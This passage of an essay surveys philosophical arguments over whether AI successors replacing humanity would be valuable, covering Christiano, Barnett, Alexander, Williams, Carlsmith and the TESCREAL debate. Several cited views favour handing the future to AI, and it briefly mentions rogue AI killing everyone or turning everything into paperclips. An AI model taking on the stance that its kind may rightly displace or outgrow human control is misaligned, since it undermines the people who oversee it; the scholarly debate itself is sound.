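In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons people might be glad if AI spread through the universe. It might want what we want, or it might flourish on its own terms and people could be happy for it. He worked mainly on the first possibility and considered the second a plausible fallback. He didn't think every machine would deserve this goodwill, and he worried that people would extend it too easily to a machine that merely seemed sympathetic.

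In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett argues that even AIs with different preferences from ours will probably be conscious. He also expects them to share most of our social and moral concepts, because developers will train them on human writing. He would let them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would human children.

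Understanding a concept doesn't mean caring about it, though. A swindler understands honesty well because his work depends on knowing when other people expect it. Barnett's argument is a good reason to expect successors that humans could talk to, but a weaker reason to expect kind ones. He also proposed sharing control, which is much less than giving up the planet.

Scott Alexander, the author of *Should The Future Be Human?*, described two futures and said he would be on different sides in each. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, quarrel over politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In the other, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips and erases all record of us. He expected the default to fall somewhere between them, and listed what he would want to know about the successors:

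- whether they are conscious
- whether they are separate individuals or one enormous hive mind
- whether they care about art, philosophy and other things that a single-minded optimiser has no use for

He was most confident that humans and AIs won't merge by default. Surgeons could already implant a gun in somebody's arm, but nobody wants that. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but then the humans stopped adding anything. Page, More and Sutton all relied to some extent on people merging with the machines. If chess is a good guide, a person who merged with an AI would either hold it back or change so thoroughly that Vinge's question about the embryo and the child would apply.

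*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a 2024 commentary, makes the most direct argument about unconscious successors. It responds to a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to prepare artificial successors in case a pandemic or climate change destroyed humanity. The commentary describes a longer life spent as a kind of sleepwalker, gaining encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano without being aware of any of it, which few people would want. It then describes a world full of machines like the game-playing program AlphaZero, each advancing its field with nobody there to notice, and suggests that such a world would have little value.

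The sleepwalker example is a strong argument against insuring humanity with machines that feel nothing, because most people wouldn't accept that insurance for themselves, though someone who thinks knowledge is valuable in itself can disagree. The proposal also has a practical problem. If a rogue AI kills everyone, it may take the successors' computers for its own purposes, and friendly machines able to stop it could presumably have saved the humans too.

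### Force, trust and taking sides

Even if the machines were conscious, separate individuals who made art, Alexander still felt some resistance to being replaced by them, which he tried to explain with a story about aliens. A fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thought that if humans found a clever way to defeat them, even Page would want to use it. He asked whether this was any more "speciesist" than it would have been racist for Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He explained that the aliens would be violating the humans' rights to life, liberty and property, and said he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force.

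*Unpicking Extinction*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar position with a shorter argument. Its author finds it hard to regard anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor. But he would see nothing bad in everybody gradually changing into something else, since people already accept transplants, laser eye surgery and birth control implants.

These arguments rule out the massacre in the table's first column, but not the outcome in the middle column, where nobody dies by violence. Bernard Williams went further in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He imagined benevolent, fair and well-informed visitors who conclude that things would go better without us. Williams thought the right question to ask a human inclined to help them was "Which side are you on?" He argued that humans are important to us, and that we have no other point of view from which to decide. He didn't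 claim that humans are important to the universe.

The obvious reply is that a racist could ask the same question. Williams answered that racists seldom offer "he's white" as a reason by itself, and usually invent some defect in the other race, whereas people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason in everyday life. That fairly describes how people think, but it doesn't settle who is on our side. An uploaded grandmother may have no human body, and a parent may care more about an artificial child than about a stranger. Loyalty to people one knows could include some machines but exclude the ones Moravec imagined in space.

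Some philosophers defend humanity more directly, by arguing that its existence has value in itself, beyond the welfare of its members. Fanciullo argues against them in *Why prevent human extinction?*. Williams doesn't need this claim, because he asks only what humans have reason to care about. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* doesn't need it either. It argues that longtermists ignore the simple goal of "making sure that humanity remains human". The essay opposes genetic engineering and tampering with brains as well as AI, so it would oppose More's hope of becoming something better almost as much as Moravec's hope of replacement.

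The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why some people are so afraid of other minds. He finds what he calls "deep atheism" in the part of the AI-risk debate that descends from Yudkowsky. A deep atheist stops trusting not only God but also nature, tradition, teachers and intelligence by itself, and concludes that nobody will take care of us if we don't do it ourselves. This closely describes the trust Yudkowsky gave up when he stopped believing that a superintelligence would be moral.

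Carlsmith pointed out that deep atheism mixes a rule of reasoning, that wishes are not evidence and the truth may be horrible, with a set of claims about how far particular things deserve trust. A person can follow the rule strictly and still conclude from the evidence that somebody is trustworthy. So the fact that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals shows only that people need evidence before trusting it. Sutton would be wrong to trust it without any, but Yudkowsky also needs evidence that it will almost certainly kill everyone.

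Someone who trusts no other mind will want to control them all. In *What does it take to avoid tyranny towards to the future?*, Carlsmith (2024) discussed C. S. Lewis's fear that one generation with enough power over nature would decide what every later generation values. Hanson objected to controlling the values of machines for the same reason, and the objection applies whether or not the later generations are human. Patel's comparison with parents seems to deserve more attention here than he gave it, since teaching a child honesty leaves the child free to decide most other things.

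### How much of this comes from the extropians?

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group the movements behind the race for superintelligence under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The grouping implies that the later movements descend from the earlier ones, but the evidence for this varies a great deal from writer to writer.

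Yudkowsky's connection is personal, since he argued on the extropians' list himself. Carlsmith's is less direct. He cites Yudkowsky at length and has attended a winter gathering of rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's later writing, but this links him to Yudkowsky's thinking after Yudkowsky had abandoned his old views. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* cites *Mind Children* and Minsky's *Scientific American* article as earlier versions of the idea it discusses.

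Sutton also cites Moravec, but for a chart of the growth of computing power that Moravec drew in 1998. Sutton's slides reproduce it with the caption that the power available for $1,000 doubles every 18 months. That would be a ten-thousandfold increase in twenty years, ten times as much as Moravec had assumed in 1989. The slides give a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never arrives. They also contrast an age of "replicators" with an age of "design", which sounds much like Moravec's genetic takeover. The chart shows that Sutton knew some of Moravec's work, but only a resemblance links their philosophies.

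Shiller's connection is weaker still, since he cites neither Moravec nor the extropians. He takes his principles from Derek Parfit's work on future generations and Julian Savulescu's argument that parents should choose the child with the best expected life. He also rejects the usual transhumanist alternative, improving existing humans, because he expects it to be harder than creating new beings. Torres cites him as an example of the transhumanists and longtermists who want our species to die out, but Shiller reached that view from ordinary academic ethics.

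The effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are closest in tone to the early enthusiasts. Alexander quotes their website, where they profess "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". The resemblance doesn't show that they learned this view from Moravec. Belonging to the same mailing list wouldn't show agreement either, since More, den Otter and Yudkowsky were all on the extropians' list and wanted three different futures.
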